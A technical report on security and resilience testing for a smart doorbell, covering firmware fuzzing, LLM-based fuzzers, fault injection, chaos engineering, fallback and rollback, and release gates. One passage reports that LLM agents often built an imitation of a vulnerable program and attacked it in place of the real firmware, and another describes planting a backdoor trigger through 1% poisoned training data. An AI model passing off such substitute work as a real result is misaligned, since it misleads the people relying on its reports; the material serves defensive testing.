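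A single long fuzzing run can easily miss a bug. Most of the fuzzers reliably triggered one bug in a simplified radio program, but only one fuzzer triggered it in the original radio code, and only in one run out of ten. At that rate, a team would need 29 runs of that fuzzer for a 95% chance of finding the bug.

High code coverage can result from a bug. In a thermostat program, a memory error let Fuzzware's inputs redirect the processor to code that normal execution could never reach. The researchers fixed the error, repeated the test, and found that the error had accounted for more than 35% of the original coverage. A developer who used coverage to decide when to stop testing would have stopped too early.

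Easily triggered bugs also hide others. Fuzzing a program for a door lock produced about 1,600 crashes, mostly from one bug, and both the original researchers and five later teams overlooked another bug among them. A developer should fix the bug that causes the most crashes and then run the fuzzer again, instead of sorting through every crash.

### What a maker has that an outsider lacks

A doorbell maker has the source code, the real hardware and the symbols (the function and variable names that compilers usually strip from the shipped version). Having these removes or reduces most of the problems that *SoK* reports. Where the table gives two percentages, they are shares of the crash reports from two fuzzers, Fuzzware and MultiFuzz.

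| Problem | How often it occurred | What the maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown load address | 2,103 of 4,571 samples stopped here | Read it from the build files |
| Wrong memory map | 70% and 56% | Take the map from the build files and the chip's manual |
| Instructions the emulator doesn't support | 6% and 2% | Compile a test version without them, or change emulator |
| Long waits at start-up | A common cause of hangs | Shorten them in a test version |
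| Badly timed interrupts and wrong peripheral behaviour | 9% and 31% | Replace the drivers with simple test versions, and repeat crashes on the device |
| Crashes with no clear cause | The diagnosis tool missed the underlying cause all 98 times | Use symbols, a debugger and a sanitizer |

The percentages don't predict how many false crashes would remain with a correct memory map, because the firmware would run further and might then reach a peripheral that the emulator imitates badly.

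Developers can often avoid rehosting by compiling the code that handles outside data, such as the packet reader and the update checker, as an ordinary computer program with a sanitizer and fuzzing it there. They then replay each input that caused a crash on a real doorbell with a debugger attached, since the same memory error may not visibly crash the device. This method doesn't test the drivers or the device's exact timing, so the complete firmware still needs some fuzzing on the device.

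### Fuzzing network protocols

Testers can miss flaws even when they have the source code. Google publishes OpenThread, the main open-source software for Thread, a low-power radio network that many smart-home devices use. Thread also carries messages for Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers work together. OpenThread's developers already fuzz it, but *ThreadFuzzer* (Siroš, Singelée and colleagues, 2025) found five flaws that the existing set-up for fuzzing radio packets had not detected.

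That set-up always put the simulated device in the same state, as the leader of a new network, and then sent it a packet. The flaws appeared in other states, such as when a device was joining a network. After the researchers extended the set-up to cover six states, they found all five flaws and a sixth. A doorbell maker should fuzz the device during setup, in normal use and while it is installing an update.

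ThreadFuzzer has OpenThread build a valid message, then changes some of the message's fields before OpenThread encrypts it and adds checksums. If a fuzzer changed finished packets instead, the receiver would reject nearly all of them. Only about one random change in 65,000 would pass a 16-bit checksum alone.

Four of the five flaws made the program stop at an internal check, and the fifth overwrote memory. Some were easy to trigger. One made the device stop when the address prefix length field was set to 255. Random changes to the fields triggered it after 229 attempts on average, or about 78 seconds on a simulated device. Google fixed the flaws after the team reported them.

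Several of the flaws also affected products on sale. To detect crashes in those, the team used a counter in Matter devices that records how often they restart. Suppose the tester makes 20 attempts with altered messages and deliberately restarts the device 21 times. If the counter has risen by 22, one of the attempts caused a crash, and the tester repeats them one at a time to find out which. The counter doesn't reveal memory errors that leave the device running. The messages came from a router on the device's own network, so the test shows what a hacked router could do, but not necessarily what a nearby attacker without access to the network could.

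Sealed firmware needs a different approach, because the tester can't simply reuse its code for building packets. Bley, Scharnowski and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) built Pemu, which sends test packets to rehosted firmware and uses the replies and code coverage to identify the firmware's protocols. It then wraps the fuzzer's data in valid packets so that some reaches the application behind the network code. Pemu raised average coverage by 40.7% with the fuzzer Fuzzware and 39.2% with Hoedur, but by only 8.5% with a third fuzzer. It also found all 12 known flaws in an existing test set and five new bugs.

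A protocol can have serious flaws that don't cause crashes. *IoTFuzzSentry* (2025) examined a TP-Link smart plug whose command packets contain no authentication data. A fuzzer can change the length and command fields and look for crashes, but the plug doesn't crash when it obeys a valid command from an unauthorized sender. The tester therefore has to list which commands need authentication, send each one without it, and check whether the device acts.

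### What language models add to fuzzing

In *5UGUE*, Hua, Udeshi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model control of the whole fuzzing process for 5G devices. The model chooses which message to alter and how, sends it by radio to a real device, reads the log and decides what to try next. After five tests in a row without a crash or a new state, the system makes the model review its strategy.

Tests of 5uGue, a fuzzer that uses a language model, covered five commercial devices and six language models. In its best runs, 5uGue caused 167 crashes, 31 of them distinct, in 49 to 133 minutes. The best runs of an earlier fuzzer without a language model caused 13 crashes, six of them distinct, in 150 minutes. Average runs would better indicate what a device maker could expect.

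Across all the experiments, the team identified 46 distinct crashes, 44 of which other researchers had already reported to the manufacturers. The other two were serious flaws in MediaTek modems. By default, the system searches the web for earlier research before it starts, which may explain some of the overlap. Even so, a device maker that buys a modem would want to know about a known flaw that its supplier hasn't fixed.

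The method also worked on Bluetooth Classic after small changes to the code, where it found an average of 1.6 distinct crashes. Hua and colleagues describe two other language-model fuzzers for smart-home protocols. LLMIF generates test messages for Zigbee, another low-power radio network, and mGPTFuzz turns the Matter specification, which is more than 1,000 pages long, into instructions for a fuzzer.

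LLM agents still find it harder to set up a test than to choose the test inputs. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers mostly use agents for the parts of fuzzing that need reasoning, such as writing starting inputs, and less for the infrastructure. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process by giving five models only the catalogue number of a known flaw in an IoT device and asking them to find the firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw. Each model attempted 30 flaws three times each, for a total of 450 runs.

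The models succeeded in eight of the 150 combinations of model and flaw (5.3%). Rehosting was the main obstacle, and 12 of the 16 successful runs avoided its hardest part. In six of those runs, the firmware was for the same type of processor as the test computer, and in the other six, the model used a version of the system made for virtual machines. Stronger models have come out since the test, so the success rate may now be higher.

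In 45.3% of the runs, the model wrote an imitation of the vulnerable program and attacked that instead. A maker who read only the final report could easily mistake this for a real finding. The maker should give the agent a working test version of the firmware, and accept a reported flaw as real only after someone has run the agent's input on a real doorbell and seen the doorbell fail.

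## How is the recovery of the whole system tested?

Even a doorbell with well-tested firmware will one day lose its cloud service, its Wi-Fi or its detector. Testers use fault injection, which means causing such failures on purpose, to see how the system responds. They measure how much service the owner loses, how soon anyone notices the failure and how long recovery takes.

### The resilience curve

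Let Q(t) be the quality of service at time t, from 0 (none) to 1 (normal). For the doorbell, Q could be the share of test visits that produce a correct alert on the owner's phone within ten seconds. The resilience curve is a plot of Q over time. According to *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), the measure comes from a 2003 study of how communities withstand earthquakes.

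The resilience loss is the area between the curve and normal service, from the start of the failure until full recovery:

loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

Suppose a fault cuts Q from 1 to 0.4 for 10 minutes, after which service recovers linearly over 20 minutes. The system loses 0.6 × 10 = 6 service-minutes during the first period and half of 0.6 × 20, or another 6, during the recovery, for a total of 12. If a different fault holds Q at 0.7 for an hour, the system loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 service-minutes. By this measure the second fault is worse, even though it reduces service less, because it lasts longer.

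A burglar might prefer the deep one. If the owner can't rely on the doorbell when Q is below 0.5, the deep failure leaves the house unprotected for more than 13 minutes and the shallow one never does. The maker should therefore set three limits besides the loss: the minimum service that the system must never lose, the time to detect a fault, and the time to recover from it. For the doorbell, they might look like this:

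| Fault | Minimum service | Detect within | Recover within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud service stops | The indoor chime rings and the device saves video | 1 minute | 5 minutes after the service returns |
| Someone jams the Wi-Fi | The device saves video and the lock opens from inside | 10 minutes | 2 minutes after the jamming stops |
| The detector crashes | Motion alerts continue without the label "person" | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
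| Power fails during an update | The doorbell can still start | The next start | 2 minutes after power returns |

*Network resilience* (2020) describes how to combine limits on performance loss and recovery time into one figure, the probability that a system stays within both. A tester has to repeat each fault to estimate this probability. If 20 repetitions all pass, the true failure rate could still be 14%.

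Detecting jamming faster can use more energy. Suppose the doorbell sends the cloud a short message every five minutes, and the cloud warns the owner after two missed messages, which is 5 to 10 minutes after jamming starts. If each message takes 0.1 joules, the standby life of Moosmann and colleagues' device would fall from 347 days to 139. Sending a message every half hour would leave 277 days, but the burglar would have at least half an hour before the owner was warned.

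### Comparing two curves

Losing 12 service-minutes gives an average Q of 0.60 over the half-hour of the failure, or 0.992 over the whole day. A maker could quote either figure, so a result needs to include its time window. The test also needs to define the end of recovery, because service may reach 95% of normal quickly but take hours to regain the rest.

Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, point out that results are hard to reproduce when analysts mark the stages of a curve by hand. They trained models to mark the stages automatically, using 457 simulated runs in which one to three of four Wi-Fi access points or mobile base stations failed. The best models' average error in the overall resilience measures was below 1% on these networks and between 1.65% and 9.56% on a simulated airport that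 the models hadn't trained on. A tester who injects a fault already knows when it started, so the method is more useful for records of real outages.

The area also depends on the strength of the attack, as *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) notes. A doorbell that loses 5 service-minutes in a weak attack may be less resilient than one that loses 12 in a strong attack. To compare two versions of a product, the tester has to inject the same fault at the same strength into both.

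### Breaking things in a planned way

Chaos engineering applies fault injection to a running system or a close copy of one. Netflix pioneered the practice in 2008 to protect its video streaming. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) reviewed 96 sources on it in *Chaos Engineering*. They describe it as an addition to ordinary tests, which mostly check known functions under expected conditions and can miss failures that spread between services.

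An experiment on the doorbell could go as follows:

1. State the normal behaviour in numbers, such as an alert within ten seconds on 98% of test visits.
2. Predict the effect of one fault. If the cloud's video store fails, alerts should still arrive, but without a picture.
3. Limit the damage. Use 20 test doorbells and no customers' devices, and write a program that removes the fault if anything outside the test is affected.
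4. Inject the fault while test visits continue, and record Q(t).
5. Remove the fault and check that everything returns to normal.
6. Repair what went wrong, then repeat the same experiment.

Suppose the alerts stop in step 4 because the notification program waits a minute for a picture that never arrives. The developer can limit the wait to two seconds. Testing each part separately would not have found this problem, because each part worked on its own.

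The tester should measure alerts on the phone as well as on the server. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) explains that most chaos tools measure success with server metrics, such as response times and error rates, which don't show how a failure looks to someone using an app.

Language models can help choose which faults to inject. *ChaosEater* (2025) gives a model the system's configuration and normal behaviour, and asks it for the faults most likely to reveal a weakness. The team still has to decide which of those faults are safe to inject.

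### When a fault can move a motor

Injecting faults is riskier in a physical system than in the cloud, where a team can simply restart a server it stopped on purpose, because harm done by a robot's arm can't be undone. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) argues that in industrial control systems, testers must keep the stress they inject within limits that protect people and the process. Teams therefore test in simulation first, which also lets them run thousands of faults overnight.

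*EAST* (2026) describes fault injection for robots and similar machines in digital twins, which are simulated copies. A fault can alter what the machine observes, its instructions, the objects around it, its movement commands or their timing. The tester sets the random seeds in advance so that anyone can repeat a run that ended badly.

The next step is to connect real controllers to simulated machinery. In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) linked car controllers from a Toyota testbed to a simulated military vehicle. They imitated malware that kept the engine's cooling fan running, which takes about a quarter of the torque available to the wheels. The defence monitored the coolant temperature, waited to rule out a brief anomaly, and reinstalled the fan controller's firmware, which took the controller offline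 for 20 seconds.

In two runs, the malware started after 283 and 619 seconds, and fuel efficiency began to fall 24 and 50 seconds later. During the affected period, the area under the fuel efficiency curve was 10.76% and 11.42% smaller than normal. The delay probably varied because the malware does nothing until the fan should switch off. A test with a single start time would have missed this variation. The fan controller was simulated, so the runs are better evidence about the measurement method than about how real controllers recover.

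The team should use real motors only after that, and in an isolated testbed. For the doorbell, the team should mount the smart lock on a workbench instead of a door and add a switch that cuts the motor's power independently of the software under test. The bench test should include a jammed bolt, since a simulation may leave out that failure. On doors in use, the team should inject only faults that cannot trigger a command to the lock.

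### Nearly 12,000 failures in cloud and edge computers

A doorbell's cloud service may run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over a group of computers and restarts programs that fail. Some makers also run part of the service at the edge, on computers close to the devices. *Resilience Evaluation of Kubernetes in Cloud-Edge Environments via Failure Injection* (Chen, Goudarzi and Toosi, 2025) reports 11,965 experiments comparing cloud-only and cloud-edge arrangements.

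The researchers ran two applications, an image recogniser built as one program and an online shop made of 13 services, on groups of four and eight computers. To imitate edge computers, they gave some machines a network delay of 200 milliseconds and dropped 10% of their packets. Each experiment began with a health check. The researchers' software then injected a fault at one of four strengths, sent requests, collected the results, removed the fault and repeated the health check. The faults included stopped programs and computers, and slow or broken network links.

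Chen and colleagues conclude that the cloud-only arrangement was 47% more resilient when bandwidth was short, and that response times in the mixed arrangement were 80% more stable when the network was delayed or split. But the mixed arrangement was slower under every network fault. Its apparent stability may come partly from the scoring, which divides the change in an arrangement's response time by its usual standard deviation. Suppose one system normally answers in 0.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another in 1 second with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both slow down by half a second, the first scores 5 and the second scores 1, so the second looks more stable even though its users wait longer. The baseline also came from runs with the weakest fault instead of runs without a fault.

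Average response time was also misleading when packet loss reached its maximum. It fell because most requests failed and the average included only the few that succeeded. A tester can avoid this by defining Q as the share of all requests answered in time.

The comparison of the two applications has a similar weakness. On four computers, 18.8% of experiments failed with the image recogniser and 43.4% with the shop. The paper attributes the difference to the shop's many services, but the two programs also do different work. The results cover service during a fault but not how long recovery took, so the most useful part for a doorbell maker is the cycle of checks. Without the second health check, damage left over from one experiment could distort the results of the next.

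### Deciding whether to carry on during an attack

A robot under attack can't always wait for a technician. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, tested a program that decides whether the robot should continue. It checks that the attack hasn't reached any part the task requires and that estimated performance is still above a threshold. If either check fails, the program looks for a repair that would satisfy both, and halts the robot if there is none.

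The team ran eight attack scenarios on a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. In two of them, the attacker stopped both arms, and estimated performance fell to 0.67, below the threshold of 0.72. In one of these, no repair was possible and the robot halted. In the other, the program could restore one arm, so the estimate rose to 0.81 and the robot finished its task. In another scenario, the attacker slowed the left wheels and one arm. The program restored the wheels, and the robot finished 1.8 seconds late.

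The performance figures come from a formula, not from the robot's movements. With k non-essential parts under attack, the estimate in the first pair is e^(−0.2k), which gives 0.67 for two parts and 0.82 for one. The program also learned of every attack immediately, and every repair worked. The scenarios therefore show that the program mostly follows its own rules (in one of the eight, the robot halted according to the paper's table but finished according to its text). They don't show how well a robot would recover from a real attack.

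The halt is worth testing. The robot stopped even though its task didn't require the arms, so an attacker who can't reach the wheels might still stop it by attacking parts it isn't using.

### Overloading the defence

Defences can run out of memory or time as well. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (Tolay, 2026) describes a design for a gateway, the computer that connects IoT devices to the internet. A model scores the risk of each traffic flow, and a controller responds with a temporary action, such as a rate limit or a block. The controller writes the action into a table that a fast packet filter in the Linux kernel reads.

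An attacker could fill that table, or flood the logs, the alerts or the queue of decisions waiting for an explanation. Tolay proposes testing the gateway under each kind of overload and comparing the results with those under normal load. The tester would record how full the table gets, how many records the gateway drops, its processor and memory use, and whether it recovers. The paper reports no measurements.

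Suppose a filter's table holds 10,000 blocked addresses and each entry expires after 60 seconds. An attacker who fakes 150 new addresses a second never fills it, because at most 9,000 entries exist at once. At 200 a second, the table is full after 50 seconds. The filter may then let new attackers through, or it may block everyone, including a patient's heart monitor. A tester should flood the table at both rates, check what the filter does when the table is full, and time how long normal service takes to return once the flood stops.

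### Two problems at once

A system can survive an attack and an outage separately and still fail when they coincide. Suppose the doorbell sends doubtful pictures to a larger detector in the cloud, and rings an indoor chime through a home hub when the cloud is down. The tester makes 20 approaches under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Approaches that alert the owner |
|---|---|
| No fault | 20 of 20 |
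| Visitor wears an adversarial patch | 19 of 20 |
| Cloud service is down | 19 of 20 |
| Patch and outage together | 1 of 20 |

If the two problems acted independently, about 18 approaches would still succeed under both. The actual result is far worse because the cloud detector was the defence against the patch. Testing each fault separately will miss such dependencies. A team can't test every combination, so it should start with those that an attacker can arrange or wait for, such as jamming during a break-in.

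Alotaibi calls for tests of this kind, such as a PGD attack with 30% packet loss, but the review's case study doesn't include one. Alotaibi trained a small neural network to detect attacks in ToN-IoT, a set of 211,043 network flows, then altered the flows with FGSM and PGD. At the largest perturbation size, 0.15, FGSM lowered accuracy from 99.99% to 94.50%. After adversarial training, accuracy under the same attack was 99.86%. PGD is normally the stronger attack, but it lowered the original network's accuracy only to 99.39%, which suggests that its settings were poor. The study involved no outage and didn't measure recovery, so it tested only robustness.

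To add packet loss to such a test, the developer should delete packets before the flow exporter summarises them. Losing 3 packets out of 10 changes the packet count, byte count and gaps between packets, so the loss alone may change how the detector classifies the flow.

Recovery can also cause another failure, because many devices may reconnect at once. If 100,000 doorbells lose their cloud service and each retries every ten seconds, the service receives 10,000 requests a second when it returns. If it can handle only 1,000, it may fail again. If each doorbell instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes before retrying, the rate drops to about 167 a second. The team can test this with simulated doorbells before selling any real ones.

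### When the model should hand over

A model can abstain, or decline to answer, when it is too uncertain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists three situations when abstaining is legitimate: the input is unlike the training data, the input is very rare, or the possible answers overlap so much that errors are likely. Many systems decide whether to abstain based on the model's highest score.

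Whether a model should abstain depends on how much harm its fallback does compared with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful, the model should hand over to the fallback whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. The doorbell could send "movement at the door" when the "person" score is between 0.3 and 0.6. This only helps if the scores are reliable. If an adversarial patch lowers the score to 0.05, the detector misses the person with high confidence and never hands over. A separate rule can cover that case, such as an alert whenever something stays in front of the motion sensor for 20 seconds.

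Anything that moves should fall back on a simple rule in ordinary code. A smart lock can ignore remote commands when the system may be unreliable, but it must still open from inside. The safe action depends on the machine, since stopping is usually right for a robot arm but may be dangerous for a cooling pump.

### Triggering the fallback on purpose

Attackers may find the fallback easier to defeat than the model. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that accept an answer only if a program can prove that no small change to the input would alter it, and otherwise abstain and use a fallback. By poisoning 1% of the training data, they planted a trigger that lowered the share of inputs with such a proof by up to 95 percentage points. The trigger doesn't appear in ordinary test data, so a normal evaluation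 would not reveal it. The existing defences they adapted had little or no effect.

The proofs remained correct, but the system could hardly use its model. Suppose a warehouse's cameras take 1,000 pictures an hour and send 2% of them, or 20, to a guard who can check 60 an hour. If an attacker raises the share to 30%, the guard receives 300 pictures an hour and the backlog grows by 240 every hour, so a picture of a real intruder may go unchecked for hours.

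A tester should keep the system in its fallback mode for a full day and check that the minimum service survives. The test should also check how easily an outsider can trigger the fallback and how the system leaves it. A device that returns to normal as soon as one good picture arrives may switch back and forth all night, while one that waits for a technician lets an attacker disable the model by triggering the fallback once. A fixed time limit, followed by a check of the model on stored pictures, avoids both problems.

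### Returning to an earlier version

When an update fails, the device can go back to the previous working version if it has room to store both. The low-power camera in *HyperCam* has 2 megabytes of permanent storage, so two copies of a 1.2-megabyte program would not fit.

Attackers can also exploit rollback. Suppose the doorbell returns to its previous firmware after three failed starts, and the latest update fixed a flaw that let strangers open the lock. An attacker who finds a packet that crashes the new version can send it three times, wait for the old version to start, and use the flaw. The maker can prevent this by storing the number of the oldest safe version in memory, where the firmware can't lower it, and blocking anything older from starting. If no safe earlier version exists, the doorbell should start a minimal program that can only ring the chime and download a repair.

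A tester can check how a smart doorbell recovers from a failed update using only one device. They cut the power at 50 different moments during an update, including while the doorbell is changing the record of which version to start, and confirm each time that it starts again. They then crash the new version repeatedly and try to make the doorbell run the old one. The model needs the same tests as the firmware. If the doorbell restores only one of them, it may start normally but recognise nobody, because an older model may expect pictures of a different size.

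## How can these tests be built into development from the first prototype?

A team can run a small set of attacks and faults as soon as a prototype works, automate the tests that are easy to repeat, and leave those that need volunteers or outside experts until a release. Starting early helps most when the tests find hardware problems, because an update cannot add memory to a chip that is already installed. A programming error often costs little more to fix late than early.

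### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft from NIST, that the earlier a team addresses security, the less effort and money it generally needs to reach the same level of security. They call this "shifting left" and cite no data for it. Their claim is milder than one often made in guides to software testing, that an error costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start.

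Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the origin of the stronger claim. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. One later publication listed nine supporting "studies", but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

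The team then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded the stage at which each error arose, the stage at which they removed it, and how long the work took. The median times, in minutes per error, were:

| Where the error arose | Removed in the first review | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
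| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The only clear increase was for planning errors, which took developers three times as long to remove during unit testing (tests of single parts of the program) as in the first review.

These records stop before delivery, so they leave out recalls and customer updates. All the projects followed one development process, from the employer of two of the researchers. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the paper classifies only two as embedded systems. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios of 137 and 117 for errors fixed after delivery in large projects, but did not publish the data. Still, Boehm's curve rises about 100-fold before delivery, and these 171 projects should have shown at least part of that rise. A doorbell maker therefore can't rely on the 100-fold figure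 to justify early tests.

### What an update can't change

Hardware is a better reason to start testing early. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about a large system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in military equipment, where a vehicle's structure may last for decades and its electronics for several years, while software changes within weeks and AI models within hours.

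Suppose a memory chip with room for two complete firmware versions costs the doorbell's maker 30 cents more than a smaller one, or $30,000 more for 100,000 doorbells. If the maker buys the smaller chip and later has to replace every doorbell at $40 each, the replacement costs $4 million, about 133 times as much. For a choice like this, the old ratio can be about right. Sending a software fix to 100,000 doorbells, however, takes little more work than sending it to 100.

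The maker should therefore start with tests that could change an order for parts:

| Choice | What it limits later | Check before ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Image sensor and lens | How well any detector can see a dark coat at night | Film 20 night approaches with each candidate |
| Processor | How many pictures the doorbell can examine per visit | Time ten pictures in a row on a development board |
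| Permanent storage | Whether a working version survives a failed update | Add up the size of two full versions, with room for growth |
| Start-up protection | Whether the doorbell can refuse altered or outdated firmware | Try to install both |
| Battery | How often the doorbell can report that it is online | Calculate battery life at several intervals |
| Motion sensor | Whether the doorbell notices a visitor whom the detector misses | Walk past with the detector switched off |

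### Is it worth testing a prototype that will change?

Developers may object that they will replace the prototype's model next week, so any robust accuracy they measure today will soon be out of date. That is true, and it's a good reason to postpone expensive attacks on the model. An early test is worth running if

p × (L − E) > c

where p is the chance that it finds a problem, E is the cost of fixing that problem now, L is the cost of fixing it later, and c is the cost of the test.

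Suppose a test takes one person-day and has a 10% chance of finding something. If it can only find coding errors that would take an extra hour to fix later, it saves six minutes on average and isn't worth the day it takes. If it could reveal that the image sensor is too weak at night, and changing the sensor later would take 60 extra person-days, it saves six person-days on average.

Automating a test reduces the work needed for each run. If a script takes eight hours to write and the team runs it 200 times, that is less than two and a half minutes of work per run. The team can also use the same script on the next model. A colleague's week of work on an adaptive attack against one defence loses most of its value once the team drops that defence, so the team should wait until the design settles before attempting one.

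### Turning threats into tests

In the requirements stage, the team writes its threat models and turns each threat into a measurable requirement. "A burglar might fool the camera" is too vague. A testable version is "The owner gets an alert in all 60 trials when a burglar who knows the doorbell's brand but can't touch it walks up at night with a hood and umbrella." The team also names the person who must act if the test fails.

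To avoid overlooking threats, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, use STRIDE, a checklist with six headings. For the doorbell, they could produce these entries:

- Spoofing: a stranger sends the lock a forged command.
- Tampering: an intruder alters an update.
- Repudiation: someone opens the door and deletes the record of it.
- Information disclosure: recordings leak.
- Denial of service: a burglar jams the Wi-Fi.
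- Elevation of privilege: a malformed packet gives a stranger control of the firmware.

The umbrella doesn't fit well under any of these categories, because the burglar doesn't forge or break into anything. The team should therefore also go through NIST's list of attacks on models. The *SecMLOps* paper likewise adds threats specific to machine learning, such as poisoned data and adversarial examples.

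Some threats lead to a design change instead of a test, and the maker may accept others, such as a burglar smashing the doorbell with a hammer. Booth and colleagues recommend recording the reason for each exception and reviewing it periodically. Giving each exception an expiry date helps, because a risk that is acceptable for 50 trial doorbells may not be acceptable for 100,000.

The resulting list might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative, and each maker should set its own according to the harm a failure could cause.

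| Test | Metric | Threshold | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures from new homes | People missed | At most 4% | Block the release |
| PGD and Square Attack at the chosen budget | Robust accuracy | At least 50% | Retrain or add a defence, then attack again |
| Approaches with hood and umbrella | Missed alerts | 0 of 60 | Block the release |
| Hostile attempts to open the lock | Times it opens | 0 of 300 | Ship without remote unlocking |
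| Detector crash | Time until plain motion alerts resume | 30 seconds | Block the release |
| Power cuts during an update | Doorbells that fail to start | 0 of 50 | Stop all updates until someone finds the cause |
| Fuzzing of code that reads outside data | Unexplained crashes | 0 | Fix the flaw and keep the input as a test |
| List of third-party components | Serious known flaws | 0 | Update the component, or record an exception with an end date |
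| Energy per event | Change from the current version | At most 10% more | Find the cause before merging the code |

### Keep whole homes out of the training data

Before training, the team has to decide which data to hold back for tests. If it mixes all its pictures and sets aside a random fifth, nearly every home will appear in both parts, and the detector can do well by recognising a familiar path or hedge. The team should instead hold back entire homes, and all the pictures from at least one camera unit, since lenses and sensors vary. By moving intrusion detectors to other networks, Hakim and colleagues showed how far performance can fall when the surroundings change.

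Pictures from one home also resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different homes. Let m be the number of pictures per home and ρ the correlation between the detector's errors within a home. A test set of n pictures is then worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 pictures from 20 homes and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about 170. If the detector gets 96% right, the margin of error is 3 points either way, instead of the 1.2 points that the standard formula gives for 1,000 independent pictures. Taking five pictures in each of 200 homes reduces it to 1.4 points.

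The same stage needs protection against data poisoning. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), an AI supplement to its general framework, recommends recording where training and test data came from, checking them for signs of tampering, and restricting who can change them. Test data need these protections as much as training data do, because someone who can delete the difficult pictures from the test set can make a poor detector pass.

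### One day of attacks on the first prototype

The first prototype may be a camera on a development board connected to a laptop. Two people can attack it in a day:

| Time | What they do | Result that could change the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Search for fixed passwords and list third-party components | The supplier no longer fixes flaws in a major component |
| 1 hour | Add noise, blur and darkness to 1,000 pictures, then run PGD | Noise alone causes many errors |
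| 2 hours | Make ten approaches each with a covered lens, a torch aimed at the camera, a hood and an umbrella | The picture contains too little detail for any detector |
| 2 hours | Switch off the router, stop the cloud program, crash the detector and cut the power, ten times each | The board can't recover without someone pressing a button |
| 1 hour | Sort the failures by whether they affect parts, design or code | A part on the order list has to change |

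Switching off the router is a legal substitute for a jammer. The only other equipment needed is a torch, an umbrella, a roll of tape and a switched power socket.

Ten trials are enough to find large weaknesses. A failure that occurs 30% of the time has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten trials, while one that occurs 10% of the time has only a 65% chance. The team should therefore record what failed and not treat ten trials without a failure as a measure of safety. Most code problems can go on the ordinary work list, but the team needs to decide what to do about hardware problems before it next orders parts.

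### Moving to the real board

When the quantised model first runs on the real board, the team should check that it gives the same labels as the copy on the computer by running the same 1,000 pictures through both. If 30 labels differ, the board may be resizing the pictures differently or swapping two colour channels. The team has to resolve the differences before using attacks prepared on the computer, because those attacks would otherwise target a slightly different system.

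Most routine tests can then run on three doorbells on a shelf. The first receives images through its camera connector while a meter measures its energy use. The second repeatedly loses power during updates, and the third loses its network, cloud service or detector. A few spares are useful because some of these tests can leave a doorbell unable to start.

### What to run on each change, each night and before release

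A test that delays every small change by an hour will tempt developers to skip it. Quick tests should therefore run each time someone changes the code, and slower ones overnight.

| When | Tests | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code change | Ordinary software tests, a search for passwords and keys, inputs that caused earlier crashes, 1,000 unaltered and 1,000 saved adversarial pictures on the 8-bit model, and simulated cloud and storage failures | 10 minutes | One computer |
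| Each night | New PGD attacks on 1,000 pictures, the Square Attack on 200, fuzzing, pictures on the real board, 50 power cuts during updates, and 30 network, cloud and detector failures | 8 hours | A computer with a graphics processor, three doorbells, a power switch controlled by software and a power meter |
| Before release | The full model protocol with an adaptive attack, 300 physical approaches, 400 attempts to open the lock, a day in fallback mode and an outside tester | 2 to 3 weeks | Finished doorbells, ten volunteers and a porch |

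The overnight work fits into one night because much of it runs in parallel. PGD with 100 steps and five random starts needs 500,000 gradient computations for 1,000 pictures, which take 28 minutes at 300 a second. The Square Attack's million queries take another 17 minutes at 1,000 a second. Fifty power cuts at five minutes each take just over four hours on one doorbell, and 30 failures at ten minutes each take five hours on another. The fuzzer can use the computer's main processor all night.

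The approaches at dusk are the slowest part of testing before a release because they take several evenings. The 400 attempts to open the lock take less than seven hours at one minute each.

A team without a graphics processor can run the new attacks once a week. It should keep the power-cut tests, which require only one doorbell and check for a failure that no later update can repair.

### Release gates and an outside tester

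A release gate is a test result that a version must reach before it ships. Booth and colleagues suggest adding security criteria to a team's existing definition of finished work, and recording approvals, rejections and exception requests. Someone whose deadline doesn't depend on the exception should decide whether to grant it.

Too many gates can block good versions by accident. If a product has 20 gates and each has an independent 5% chance of failing a good version, a good version will fail at least one gate 64% of the time. The maker should let only serious failures block a release and treat the rest as warnings to investigate.

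If a team repeats a failed test until it passes, a version with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The team can instead decide in advance to follow a failure in a noisy test with one larger test on new inputs, and to use the larger test's result. If a doorbell fails to start after a power cut, the team does not repeat the test, because one real failure shows that the fault exists.

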